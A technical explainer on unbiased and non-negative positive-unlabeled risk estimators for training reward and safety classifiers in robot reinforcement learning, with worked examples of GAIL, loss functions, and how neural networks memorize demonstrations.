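# Unbiased and non-negative positive-unlabeled risk estimators for learned reward and safety classifiers

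## Learning a reward classifier from expert examples and unlabeled rollouts

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a two-class classifier from examples of one class and an unlabeled mixture of both. It is useful when some examples are known to be good but none have been labeled bad. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey by Bekker and Davis (2018), gives the example of medical records, which list diagnosed diseases, so a disease missing from a record may be absent or undiagnosed. Similarly, a robotics laboratory can record a few dozen expert demonstrations, all of them good, while the robot's own attempts accumulate ungraded. Two formulas, the unbiased and the non-negative risk estimators, estimate a classifier's error from such data. The unbiased estimator is correct on average for a fixed classifier, but fitting a neural network to it can push the estimate below zero, which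 is impossible for a true error. The non-negative estimator prevents this but introduces some bias.

### Reward and safety classifiers

Reinforcement learning improves a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its next action, through trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that bring more total reward. In simulation, a program can compute the reward from quantities it reads directly, such as an object's height. A physical robot has camera images instead, and writing a program that turns them into a sound reward takes a lot of work. A reward classifier replaces that program. It scores how likely a state (what the robot observes at one moment) or a trajectory (a sequence of states) is to be a success, and this score serves as the reward.

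Roboticists use such classifiers routinely. *PAKT* (2026), which trains robots on assembly tasks such as peg insertion, has a separate classifier for each of its four tasks. Each classifier outputs a score from 0 to 1, and the robot gets a reward of 1 if the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. *WoVR+* (2026) feeds its classifiers three camera views stacked into one image and keeps the classifiers frozen while the policy trains.

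A safety classifier scores whether a state or action is acceptable, and training uses that score as a penalty on the reward or as a constraint on the policy. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), the positive examples are states from safe demonstrations and the unlabeled ones come from the current policy. Training alternates between updating the policy and relearning the constraint.

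Mistakes in either kind of classifier do more harm than they would in ordinary image recognition, because policy training searches for whatever scores well. On the drawer task in *CriticHack* (2026), policies trained on learned visual rewards succeeded more often but also acted on the wrong object more often. A reward taken from the simulator's ground truth raised only the success rate.

### Fifty demonstrations and a million states

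In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) simulated a robot arm that has to lift a banana-shaped object from a tray of four objects. They collected 50 expert demonstrations of the task, and the reward model receives only camera images as input. Suppose the arm has practised until its memory holds a million states.

The 50 demonstrations form the expert set, of size n_p. If the classifier scores whole trajectories, n_p is 50. If it scores single states and each demonstration lasts 200 steps, n_p is 10,000, but these states carry far less information than 10,000 independent examples because neighbouring frames of a demonstration are so similar. The million stored states form the rollout buffer, of size n_u, where a rollout is one attempt by the agent.

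Ordinary two-class training works well when a person has labeled the buffer by hand, but hand-labeling is impractical for a million states that keep changing as the policy changes. For the reward classifiers in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator steered the robot through the task and pressed a button when it had succeeded. Images marked this way got the label 1, and the rest got 0.

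### Generative adversarial imitation learning

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced a method, GAIL, that does not need the sorting. GAIL is based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy replaces the image generator, and the second network, the discriminator D, learns to distinguish the agent's states from the expert's.

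Training goes round a loop. The current policy runs and produces fresh states. The discriminator, whose output lies between 0 and 1, then takes a training step that increases

E_expert[log D(s)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s))],

where E stands for an average over states from the source named. This pushes D toward 1 on expert states and toward 0 on agent states. Finally the policy takes a step toward a higher total of the reward

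r(s) = −log(1 − D(s)).

A state with D = 0.01 earns 0.01, one with D = 0.5 earns 0.69, and one with D = 0.99 earns 4.6. The policy therefore gains by visiting states that look expert, and no one has to say what a successful lift is. (Ho and Ermon's own discriminator sees actions as well as states and is high for the agent, with log D as a cost for the policy to minimize. Turning the labels round gives exactly the reward above, the form that Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, and Xu and Denil use.)

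In Ho and Ermon's experiments with simulated bodies that had to walk, hop or run, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Learning from camera images proved much harder.

### Labeling every rollout a failure

GAIL trains its discriminator by ordinary positive-negative (PN) learning, with expert states as positives and all agent states as negatives. Early in training these labels are nearly right, because a robot arm moving at random rarely lifts anything. Xu and Denil find that the problem arises later, when the agent begins to succeed. Equally good lifts are then labeled 0 if they come from the agent and 1 if they come from the expert. Since the lifts themselves don't reveal which is which, the discriminator can stay accurate only by using features irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting.

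A small calculation shows how strongly the training loss favors using the lighting. For simplicity, it assumes that 300,000 of the million stored states belong to successful lifts, that an image always reveals whether a lift is succeeding, and that training draws expert and agent states in equal numbers. Among the successful states there are then 0.3 agent states for every expert one, so the best possible output on them is 1/1.3, about 0.77, and the best output on failures is 0. The discriminator's training error, −log D on an expert state plus −log(1 − D) on an agent state, then averages 0.70 per pair. This is the lowest error possible for a discriminator that uses only the lift, but one that also uses the lighting can reach zero.

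That floor of 0.70 rises with the agent's skill, from zero when no rollout succeeds to 1.39 when all of them do, so the discriminator gains more from using irrelevant cues as the policy improves. A discriminator that uses only the lift gives a reward of 1.47 for a successful state and zero for a failure, but one that perfectly separates expert examples from rollouts by their lighting gives zero for both, and the policy has no signal to learn from.

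Żołna and colleagues found the same thing in practice. They collected 100 human demonstrations of block lifting, then added two blocks irrelevant to the task. The GAIL discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorizing the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations. One version of GAIL ended each agent episode early, before successes could become common in the agent's data, which in effect kept the failure labels correct. Its best reward in the first 12 hours of training was about 165 out of 200 without the extra blocks and about 30 with them.

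A further test showed that the discriminator was using block positions to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's episodes. The same method did much better when the agent's episodes started from block positions copied from the demonstrations. Generic regularization, the usual remedy for memorization, cannot fix this problem, because a discriminator has to extract block positions from the image to reward lifting.

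Bekker and Davis call PN labeling the most naive assumption one can make about unlabeled data, but they also give a result that supports it. If the labeled positives are a random draw from all positives, a classifier that separates labeled from unlabeled examples ranks them in the same order as one that separates the true classes. The outputs of 0.77 and 0 above, for example, are wrong as probabilities of success but give the right ranking. However, the result holds for exact probabilities, which a large network fitted to 50 demonstrations does not produce. And if lighting differs between expert and agent, the labeled positives are not a random draw. The result therefore gives little support for PN labeling when rewards are learned from pixels.

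### Rollouts as an unlabeled mixture

Xu and Denil propose training the classifier to predict whether a state belongs to a success, rather than who produced it. They label expert states as successes and leave rollouts unlabeled, since rollouts contain both successes and failures and nobody has recorded which are which. The classifier can then give a good lift by the agent a high score without making an error. In *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020) make the same argument about image generators, whose better images come to look as real as the real ones and hardly deserve the label "fake".

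This scheme requires an estimate of the class prior η, the share of positives in the unlabeled data, which is 0.3 in the example and should rise as the policy improves. The scheme also does not determine which rollouts should get the high scores. Xu and Denil point out that this depends on the classifier's inductive bias, meaning the patterns its architecture picks up most readily. The images still contain the lighting cues, but training no longer systematically pushes the classifier to use them to give the agent's successes low scores.

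### Score, loss and risk

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, the paper that introduced the non-negative estimator, state the problem in terms of a score function g. It assigns each state a real number, above zero for success and below zero for failure. The discriminator's output is the same number squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

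D(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(s))).

A loss ℓ(g(s), y) is the penalty for giving the score g(s) to a state s whose true label is y, with y = +1 for success and y = −1 for failure. GAIL uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·g(s))). A state with a score of 2 incurs a logistic loss of 0.13 if it is a success and 2.13 if it is a failure. The sigmoid loss, 1 / (1 + exp(y·g(s))), which Kiryo and colleagues recommend for neural networks, gives 0.12 and 0.88 for the same state and never exceeds 1. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D(s)), is the logistic loss that the state would incur if it were a failure.

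The risk R(g) is the expected loss on a state drawn at random from the whole mixture of successes and failures. It splits by class:

R(g) = η · E_success[ℓ(g(s), +1)] + (1 − η) · E_failure[ℓ(g(s), −1)].

At η = 0.3, a classifier with an average loss of 0.2 on successes and 0.4 on failures has a risk of 0.06 + 0.28 = 0.34. The true risk cannot be negative because neither loss can be negative.

We cannot compute these expectations exactly, so we estimate them with averages over data, which give the empirical risk. This average is the training risk when computed on the data used to fit the classifier, and the test risk when computed on fresh data from the same source. The test risk is the one that matters for a policy, because the policy will keep reaching states that were not in the classifier's training data. A flexible network can lower the training risk while the test risk rises.

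Żołna and colleagues saw this gap when they held back from training 25 demonstrations of the block-lifting task with the extra blocks. The GAIL discriminator's output approached 1 on the demonstrations it had trained on but fell below 0.5 on the held-out ones, which means it classified unfamiliar expert behaviour as the agent's.

### Two sampling assumptions

Standard PU learning makes two assumptions about where the data come from. The first is that the expert set is a random sample of all positives, a condition Bekker and Davis discuss as "selected completely at random". Each way of lifting the banana should then make up about the same share of the demonstrations as of the successes in the buffer. If the operator always grasps the banana by the same end, this assumption fails once the arm learns to grasp the other end.

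The second assumption is that the unlabeled set is drawn separately from the full mixture, with a share η of successes and 1 − η of failures. Kiryo and colleagues call this the two-sample setting. A rollout buffer fits it fairly well, because the arm fills the buffer independently of the demonstrations. It fits less well if an engineer moves good rollouts from the buffer into the expert set. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how this changes the class prior. With η = 0.3, moving a third of the successes lowers their share of the buffer to 0.22, and an estimator that still uses 0.3 becomes biased.

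When both assumptions hold, we can easily estimate the part of the risk that comes from successes by averaging the loss over the demonstrations and multiplying by η. The other part requires the average loss on failures, which is harder to estimate because no failure is labeled. The buffer contains 700,000 failures mixed with 300,000 successes that resemble the demonstrations.

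## The unbiased risk estimator

We can estimate the total loss on the real failures by subtraction, without identifying any of them. We first compute the loss of all million states in the buffer as if every one were a failure. This total includes the losses of the 700,000 real failures and those of the 300,000 successes, which we need to remove. The demonstrations are also successes, so their average loss, again computed as if they were failures, is roughly the average loss of the 300,000. We subtract 300,000 times this average from the total.

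### Derivation

Let p(s) be the density of states in the buffer, meaning how often each state turns up there, and let p_success(s) and p_failure(s) be the densities within the two classes. The buffer is a mixture, so

p(s) = η · p_success(s) + (1 − η) · p_failure(s).

Moving the successes to the other side gives

(1 − η) · p_failure(s) = p(s) − η · p_success(s).

Now multiply both sides by ℓ(g(s), −1), the loss of state s when it counts as a failure, and add up over all states. A density times a loss, summed over states, is an average loss, so

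(1 − η) · E_failure[ℓ(g(s), −1)] = E_rollout[ℓ(g(s), −1)] − η · E_success[ℓ(g(s), −1)].

The left side is the part of the risk that seemed to need labeled failures. The right side needs only rollouts and successes, and if the demonstrations are a random sample of all successes, they can stand in for the successes. Everything up to this point is exact. Approximation enters when averages over data replace the expectations. Let L_expert(+1) be the average loss over the n_p expert states when they count as successes, L_expert(−1) the average over the same states when they count as failures, and L_rollout(−1) the average over the n_u rollout states when they all count as failures. The estimated risk is then

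η · L_expert(+1) + L_rollout(−1) − η · L_expert(−1).

This is the unbiased estimator, uPU, and its last two terms together form the negative-class term.

Minimizing η · L_expert(+1) raises the scores of the demonstrations. Minimizing L_rollout(−1) lowers the scores of all rollouts, including the good ones, which on its own would repeat GAIL's mistake. The subtracted term, η · L_expert(−1), compensates by rewarding the classifier for giving demonstrations scores that would be badly wrong if they were failures. If η is correct, then for states that look like successes, this upward push cancels the downward push from the successful rollouts on average.

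Suppose we use the sigmoid loss and η = 0.4. The demonstrations have an average loss of 0.2 when labeled as successes and 0.8 when labeled as failures, and the rollouts have an average loss of 0.41 when labeled as failures. The successes in the buffer should account for 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of that 0.41. The remaining 0.09 is the negative-class term. Failures make up 60% of the buffer, so their average loss is about 0.09 / 0.6 = 0.15. The estimated risk is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.09 = 0.17. PN labeling would count the whole 0.41 as error, although most of it comes from high scores on successful rollouts.

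The identity is also used outside robotics. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses it to train a classifier that guides generative models, and *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) uses it to fit language models to individual users when there is no representative set of bad responses.

### What "unbiased" means

Suppose an engineer fixes a classifier g before seeing any data, then repeatedly collects 50 new demonstrations and a million new rollout states, computing the estimate each time. Her estimates will vary, but their long-run average is exactly the true risk R(g), because each of the three averages is correct on average and the estimator only adds and subtracts them. The similarity of neighbouring frames makes the estimates vary more but does not bias them.

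The estimator is also consistent, meaning its scatter vanishes as both data sets grow. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, give the rate as 1/√n_p + 1/√n_u for independent examples. A bigger buffer shrinks only the 1/√n_u term.

The estimator is unbiased only if η is correct. If the engineer in the worked example assumed an η of 0.5 instead of 0.4, the same three averages would give an estimated risk of 0.11, down from 0.17. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which trains reward models with this estimator, treats η as a hyperparameter and keeps it at 0.5 throughout. Its estimates are therefore unbiased only if half of the unlabeled states are successes.

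The demonstrations must also be a random sample of all successes, or the subtraction removes the wrong amount. *PUe* (2026) addresses non-random samples by estimating how likely each positive example was to be labeled and reweighting the labeled ones accordingly.

Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only a classifier fixed in advance, whereas training uses the data to choose the classifier. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (Chou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) contrasts validation, where the classifier stays the same and the data vary, with training, where the data stay the same and the classifier varies. Training looks for a classifier with a low estimated risk, and the estimate can be low because the classifier is good or because the estimate from this sample happens to fall below the true risk.

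Suppose 1,000 classifiers all have a true risk of 0.17, and their unbiased risk estimates scatter independently around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.01, so an engineer who picks that classifier will believe its risk is 0.01 when it is actually 0.17. Training a neural network searches through far more than 1,000 candidates and uses the same 50 demonstrations to estimate the risk of each.

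Chou and colleagues tested the effect of reusing data in a related problem, where each training image is labeled with one class it does *not* belong to. The unbiased estimator for this problem also contains a subtracted loss. When each image kept the same label throughout training, the estimated risk fell far below zero. When the researchers drew a new valid label for each image on every pass through the data, the estimate fluctuated but did not stay negative. Both runs used the same objective, but fresh labels come much closer to the repeated sampling that unbiasedness assumes. A robot produces fresh rollouts all the time, but fresh demonstrations need an operator.

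### From weighted examples to symmetric losses

The estimator took several years to reach its general form. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, first train a classifier to distinguish labeled from unlabeled examples. If h is its output for an unlabeled example and c is the share of positives that carry labels, the example is positive with probability

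w = ((1 − c)/c) · (h/(1 − h)).

With c = 0.2 and h = 0.1, w is 0.44. A second round of training then uses each unlabeled example twice, as a positive with weight w and as a negative with weight 1 − w.

The accuracy of the weights depends on the accuracy of the first classifier's probabilities. In a 2017 talk, *Recent Advances on Positive-Unlabeled (PU) Learning*, Niu lists this method as the first that might be unbiased. According to Kiryo and colleagues, it is unbiased only if every positive example can be recognized as positive with certainty, which is unrealistic. Elkan and Noto also assume a single data set in which some positives are labeled. They point out that the data alone do not determine the class prior when the labeled and unlabeled examples come from separate collections, as demonstrations and rollouts do.

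Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, removed the need for individual weights. They started from the zero-one loss, which is 0 if the score has the right sign and 1 if it has the wrong one. Any state that loses 0 as a success therefore loses 1 as a failure, and vice versa. A loss is symmetric if its two values always add up to 1:

ℓ(g(s), +1) + ℓ(g(s), −1) = 1.

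The sigmoid loss has this property, and so does the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the score goes from clearly wrong to clearly right. For symmetric losses, L_expert(−1) equals 1 − L_expert(+1), and the estimator becomes

2η · L_expert(+1) + L_rollout(−1) − η.

The numbers from the worked example give 0.16 + 0.41 − 0.40 = 0.17, as before. The constant −η does not affect training, so the remaining task is to train a classifier to separate demonstrations from rollouts, with errors on the demonstrations weighted by 2η. This is cost-sensitive classification, which standard software supports.

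The formula resembles GAIL, which also compares demonstrations with rollouts but weights them equally. Let q(s) be the probability that a state s is a success. By Bayes' rule, η · p_success(s) = q(s) · p(s), so at state s the demonstrations have a total weight of 2q(s) · p(s) and the rollouts have p(s). Under the zero-one loss, classifying the state as a success gives the lower risk whenever 2q(s) exceeds 1, that is, whenever success is more likely than failure. GAIL's equal weights put the threshold at q(s) = η instead, which changes as the policy improves. This argument assumes exact densities, however, and a network flexible enough to separate 50 particular demonstrations from every rollout can push the risk estimate down to −η.

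Du Plessis and colleagues also showed that a loss that is not symmetric adds an unwanted penalty to this shortened formula. With the hinge loss, common in support vector machines, the penalty applies to very high scores on true positives and grows with the class prior. In an experiment on distinguishing handwritten zeros from sevens, the hinge loss gave an error rate of 3.55% at a class prior of 0.2, against 1.89% for the ramp loss. At a class prior of 0.9, the hinge classifier labeled every digit positive, so its error rate rose to 9.92%, against 1.78% for the ramp loss.

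With a symmetric loss that never goes negative, training can stop at a local minimum even when the model is linear. Such a loss must stay between 0 and 1, and a convex function (one whose graph never bends downward) cannot do that over the whole number line unless it is constant. The ramp loss is also flat outside a middle range, so states scored there contribute no gradient. Kiryo and colleagues prefer the sigmoid loss because its slope is never exactly zero.

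### Linear-odd losses

*Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), by the same three researchers, applies different losses to positive and unlabeled examples. This leads to the general three-term estimator. Each demonstration now contributes η times the difference ℓ(g(s), +1) − ℓ(g(s), −1), and the whole estimator is convex in the score if that difference is a straight line:

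ℓ(g(s), +1) − ℓ(g(s), −1) = −g(s).

Losses that satisfy this condition are called linear-odd. The logistic loss is one of them: at a score of 2, the difference is 0.13 − 2.13 = −2. For such losses the estimator simplifies to

L_rollout(−1) − η · (average score of the demonstrations).

For a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of features, this is convex in the weights too, so every local minimum is a global one. The hinge loss does not qualify, so the 2015 paper replaces it with a "double hinge" loss. In the paper's experiments, the double hinge loss was as accurate as the earlier non-convex method and took much less computation.

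The table follows the classification by Kiryo and colleagues. In it, z = y · g(s), which is positive when the score g(s) has the same sign as the label y.

| Loss | Formula | Type | Bounded | Convex estimator for a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | (1 − sign(z))/2 | Symmetric | Yes | No |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, (1 − z)/2)) | Symmetric | Yes | No |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(z)) | Symmetric | Yes | No |
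| Squared | (z − 1)²/4 | Linear-odd | No | Yes |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−z)) | Linear-odd | No | Yes |
| Double hinge | max(0, (1 − z)/2, −z) | Linear-odd | No | Yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | Neither | No | No |

Boundedness matters because the estimator subtracts a loss. If that loss never exceeds 1, the estimator can subtract at most η. An unbounded loss removes this limit, so a model that can keep raising the demonstrations' scores without raising the rollouts' scores can lower the estimate without bound.

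Linear-odd losses still have this weakness when the model is a neural network, but they lose their advantage because the score is no longer linear in the weights and the training problem is non-convex anyway. Niu therefore recommends the logistic or double hinge loss for simple models, and the sigmoid loss with the non-negative estimator for complex ones. Not all reward-learning papers follow this advice. Xu and Denil use the logistic loss for their discriminator, probably because GAIL does, and *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* also uses it.

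### Comparison with labeled failures

A laboratory could also pay someone to find real failures in the buffer. Niu and colleagues asked when training on positives and unlabeled data should beat PN learning, which trains on positives and n_n labeled negatives. The negatives here are true failures, not rollouts assumed to be failures.

They compare upper bounds on the estimation error, which is the gap in risk between the trained classifier and the best one in the same model family. Up to a shared factor, the bounds are

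- PN: η/√n_p + (1 − η)/√n_n
- PU: 2η/√n_p + 1/√n_u

The expert set has twice the weight in the PU bound because the estimator uses it twice, once for the loss on successes and once for the subtraction. Taking η/√n_p from both bounds shows that the PU bound is tighter exactly when

η/√n_p + 1/√n_u < (1 − η)/√n_n.

In one test, the two classes were overlapping clouds of points, with 45 labeled positives, 5 labeled negatives and η = 0.5. By the formula, PU learning has the tighter bound once there are more than 45 unlabeled points, and the measured error rates closely matched the theory. On nine benchmark data sets, with 25 positives and 5 negatives, the PU error fell as the unlabeled set grew from 10 to 300.

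Unlimited rollouts remove only the 1/√n_u term from the PU bound. With 50 independent positives and η = 0.4, the remaining bound is tighter than the bound for supervised learning with up to 112 labeled failures. At η = 0.6, this holds only up to 22 labeled failures, so labeling failures becomes more attractive as the policy improves.

The result requires a known class prior, independent examples within each set, and a symmetric loss with a limited slope. A tighter upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error, and the bounds can be loose. With 50 positives, a million rollouts, η = 0.4 and 95% confidence, the PU bound is 0.34 before adding the term for the model's complexity, for a loss that never exceeds 1.

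The most important condition is that the model family has limited complexity. Niu and colleagues measure this by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the family can match random plus and minus signs assigned to n examples. They require it to shrink at least as fast as a constant divided by √n. Linear models with bounded weights meet this condition. Niu and colleagues say that feedforward neural networks do too, but for a large network the constant can be so big that the bound is useless. If a family can fit any pattern of signs, its complexity does not shrink as n grows.

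Kiryo and colleagues trained a linear model and a neural network to separate even from odd handwritten digits. PN learning used 100 labeled positives and 50 labeled negatives, while the unbiased estimator used 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. These sizes satisfy the inequality, and the unbiased estimator did beat PN learning with the linear model. With the network, which had about 500 times as many parameters as there were labeled images, the unbiased estimator did better than PN learning on test data early in training but worse by the end.

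## Why the estimated risk falls below zero with neural networks

When η = 0.4, a classifier that labels every state a failure has a true risk of 0.4 under the zero-one loss, because it is wrong on every success and right on everything else. The unbiased estimate is also 0.4, since the demonstrations have a loss of 1 as successes and 0 as failures, and the rollouts have a loss of 0. If the classifier instead labels the 50 demonstrations successes and every other state a failure, its true risk is still 0.4, because it still labels any new success a failure. But the demonstrations now have a loss of 0 as successes and 1 as failures, so the estimate drops to −0.4.

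Fifty exceptions moved the estimate by 0.8 without improving the classifier on new states. A large neural network can make such exceptions, though a linear model usually cannot, and minimizing the unbiased estimator pushes the network to make them.

### Memorizing the demonstrations

The subtraction in the unbiased estimator works only if the demonstrations and the successful rollouts in the buffer get similar scores. When they do, raising the demonstrations' scores also raises those of the successful rollouts, and the extra rollout loss offsets the larger subtraction. But a network that recognizes the individual demonstrations can raise their scores alone and lower the score of every rollout. The estimator then still subtracts the loss expected from successful rollouts, although the buffer's average no longer includes it.

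The classifier in the worked example had expert losses of 0.2 and 0.8, a rollout loss of 0.41 and an estimated risk of 0.17. Suppose further training brings the expert losses to 0.01 and 0.99 and the rollout loss to 0.02. The negative-class term is now 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.99 = −0.376, and the estimated risk is 0.4 × 0.01 − 0.376 = −0.372. If new successes score as low as the rollouts in the buffer, the true risk is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 0.40, so the classifier is more than twice as bad as before even though the estimated risk has fallen by 0.54.

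### How far the estimate can fall

The extreme case is a network that gives every expert state a score of +t and every rollout a score of −t. With the logistic loss, an expert state then loses ln(1 + e^−t) as a success and t + ln(1 + e^−t) as a failure, and a rollout loses ln(1 + e^−t) as a failure. The unbiased estimate adds up to

−ηt + ln(1 + e^−t).

As t grows, the second part approaches zero and the first falls without limit. If new states also score −t, whether they are successes or failures, the true risk is ηt + ln(1 + e^−t). For large t, the estimate therefore falls about as fast as the true risk rises. With the sigmoid loss, the estimate instead approaches −η. The table gives the values for η = 0.5.

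| t | Logistic, estimated | Logistic, true | Sigmoid, estimated | Sigmoid, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.87 | 1.13 | −0.26 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −2.49 | 2.51 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −5.00 | 5.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

A bounded loss limits how far the estimated risk can fall below zero, but memorizing the training data can still lower it. Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, studied the related problem of estimating how much more common a data point is in one population than in another. Their objective also combines averages over two separate samples, and a flexible network can lower it by giving very large outputs on the points of one sample. They call this "train-loss hacking". When they capped the output, the network's outputs on those points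 tended to stay at the cap.

The estimated risk can fall below zero even when the network only partly separates the two data sets. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning using Random Forests via Recursive Greedy Risk Minimization* (Wilton, Koay and colleagues, 2022) derives an exact condition for decision trees, which divide the data into regions and score each region separately. With the logistic loss, the unbiased estimate has no lower limit once some region's share of the rollouts is smaller than η times its share of the expert states.

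Suppose the laboratory has 50 demonstrations of 200 states each, a million rollout states and η = 0.4. A region that contains all of one demonstration and no part of any other then needs at least 8,000 rollout states to keep the estimate bounded. With correct sampling, the successes in the buffer supply at least that many on average. But as a model divides the states more finely, more regions have too few rollout states by chance. Copying the demonstrations into the buffer hardly helps, since it adds only 200 of the 8,000. In the larger experiments by Kiryo and colleagues, the unbiased estimator overfitted even though the unlabeled set included the labeled positives.

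The estimated risk can also fall below zero with other kinds of weak supervision. In *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) train classifiers from yes-or-no answers about whether an example's class is in a given list. They attribute their negative risks to their estimator being a weighted difference of two sample averages. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) uses demonstrations of which only some have a confidence score, and its estimator can also go negative.

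### A linear model and a perceptron on handwritten digits

The digit experiment by Kiryo and colleagues fits this explanation. The unbiased estimator beat PN learning when the model was linear but ended up behind it when the model was a neural network. The linear model had one weight for each of 784 pixels, while the network, a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 100 units, had about 78,600 adjustable parameters. Both used the sigmoid loss.

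The non-negative estimator gave identical results for the linear model, so the model's negative-class term evidently stayed above zero. With fewer than 800 parameters, the model could hardly single out 100 even digits from 59,900 others, about half of them also even. Any weights that raised the labeled digits' scores also raised the scores of similar unlabeled digits, as the subtraction requires.

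The perceptron's estimated risk on the training data fell faster than that of PN learning, went below zero and kept falling, while its test risk rose. The test risk did not rise this way with the non-negative estimator.

The result held across several networks and losses. In *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers from two unlabeled sets, one with 60% positives and one with 40%. They tried a linear model and a perceptron on digits and two convolutional networks on photographs, each with the sigmoid and the logistic loss. The neural networks overfit severely and their training risk went negative, but neither happened with the linear model. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, did not solve the problem.

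### Negative estimates and poor accuracy

Sampling noise alone can also push an estimate below zero, even without training. Suppose a perfect classifier is evaluated under the zero-one loss at η = 0.4. The demonstrations have a loss of 0 when labeled as successes and 1 when labeled as failures, and the rollout loss is the share of successes in the buffer. If that share is 0.3995, the estimated risk is −0.0005. The estimate is negative about half the time, even though the classifier makes no errors.

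Large negative estimates are much less likely to come from noise. For a fixed classifier and a loss between 0 and 1, a bound from Kiryo and colleagues puts the probability of a negative-class term below zero at no more than

exp(−2a² / (η²/n_p + 1/n_u)),

where a is the term's true value. For a true value of 0.09, 50 independent demonstrations, a million independent rollout states and η = 0.4, this gives 0.6%. Like unbiasedness, the bound covers only a classifier fixed in advance. Noise moves an estimate up or down, whereas optimization keeps pushing it down for as long as training continues.

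A classifier can still be accurate when optimization drives its estimated risk slightly below zero, but an estimate near the floor of −η suggests memorization. Wilton and colleagues grew forests of randomized decision trees with the unbiased estimator, using 1,000 labeled positives per data set, and then measured the zero-one risk on training and test data. With the logistic loss, the training risk was −0.01 and the test error 1% on a data set of mushrooms, −0.08 and 11% on handwritten digits, and −0.22 and 28% on newsgroup posts. With the quadratic loss, the training risk on the digits was −0.47, close to −η, and the test error was 49% because the forest labeled practically every test digit odd.

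A classifier can also be inaccurate when its estimated risk is not negative. The classifier that labels everything a failure is useless as a reward, but its estimated risk of +0.4 is correct. GAIL's discriminator overfits even though its loss cannot be negative. Assuming too high a class prior can also make the estimate negative.

In training runs, overfitting and a negative training loss often appear together. *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Partial Label Learning with Augmented Classes* (2024) reports that accuracy rose during the first 20 passes through the data, while the training loss was positive, and declined after the loss became negative. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) also finds that overfitting often begins at almost the same moment the training loss turns negative, but only conjectures that the negative terms are responsible.

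Chou and colleagues regard the negative risk as a sign of overfitting and attribute it directly to the gradients, the directions in which training changes the network's weights. An unbiased risk estimator gives gradients that are correct on average over many samples, but with one fixed sample they can stay far from the true gradients throughout training.

Rewriting the estimator supports the view that the negative value is only a symptom. Under the sigmoid loss, dropping the constant −η from the symmetric-loss form of the estimator gives an objective that can never be negative, yet a network trained on it would memorize the demonstrations in exactly the same way. The negative value is still useful because the true negative-class term cannot be below zero, so an estimate of that term far below zero indicates a problem.

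Held-out data give a more direct check. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing between PU classifiers by "proxy accuracy", which is 2η times the share of held-out positives that the classifier labels positive, plus the share of held-out unlabeled examples that it labels negative. On average, this equals the true accuracy plus η. If η = 0.4 and a network has memorized the demonstrations, the formula gives 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 on the training data, which would mean an accuracy of 140% after subtracting η. On held-out data it gives 0 + 1 = 1, which means 60%, the network's real accuracy.

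A laboratory with 50 demonstrations could set aside ten for this purpose. Ten are too few to measure accuracy precisely, but enough to show whether the network rejects all of them. They should be whole demonstrations rather than individual frames, because a held-out frame is nearly identical to neighbouring frames in the training data.

### The reward signal after a collapse

The policy is rewarded only for its own states, and the network has learned to give all of those low scores, even though it scores the demonstrations highly. With the reward −log(1 − D(s)), a classifier that scores successes at +2 and failures at −2 gives a reward of 2.13 for a success and 0.13 for a failure. Once the scores of all rollout states have fallen to −5, successful and failed states both give a reward of 0.0067. The reward for a 200-step episode then totals 1.3 whether or not the arm lifts the banana, so it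 no longer favors lifting.

Multiplying the rewards by a large constant would help only if successes still scored slightly higher than failures. The estimator does little to preserve that gap once the network has memorized the demonstrations, because training then raises scores only on the demonstrations and lowers them on successful and failed rollouts alike. Some rollouts may still score well because they resemble a particular demonstration, for instance if the banana started in the same corner of the tray. The policy would then earn reward for that resemblance instead of for lifting the banana.

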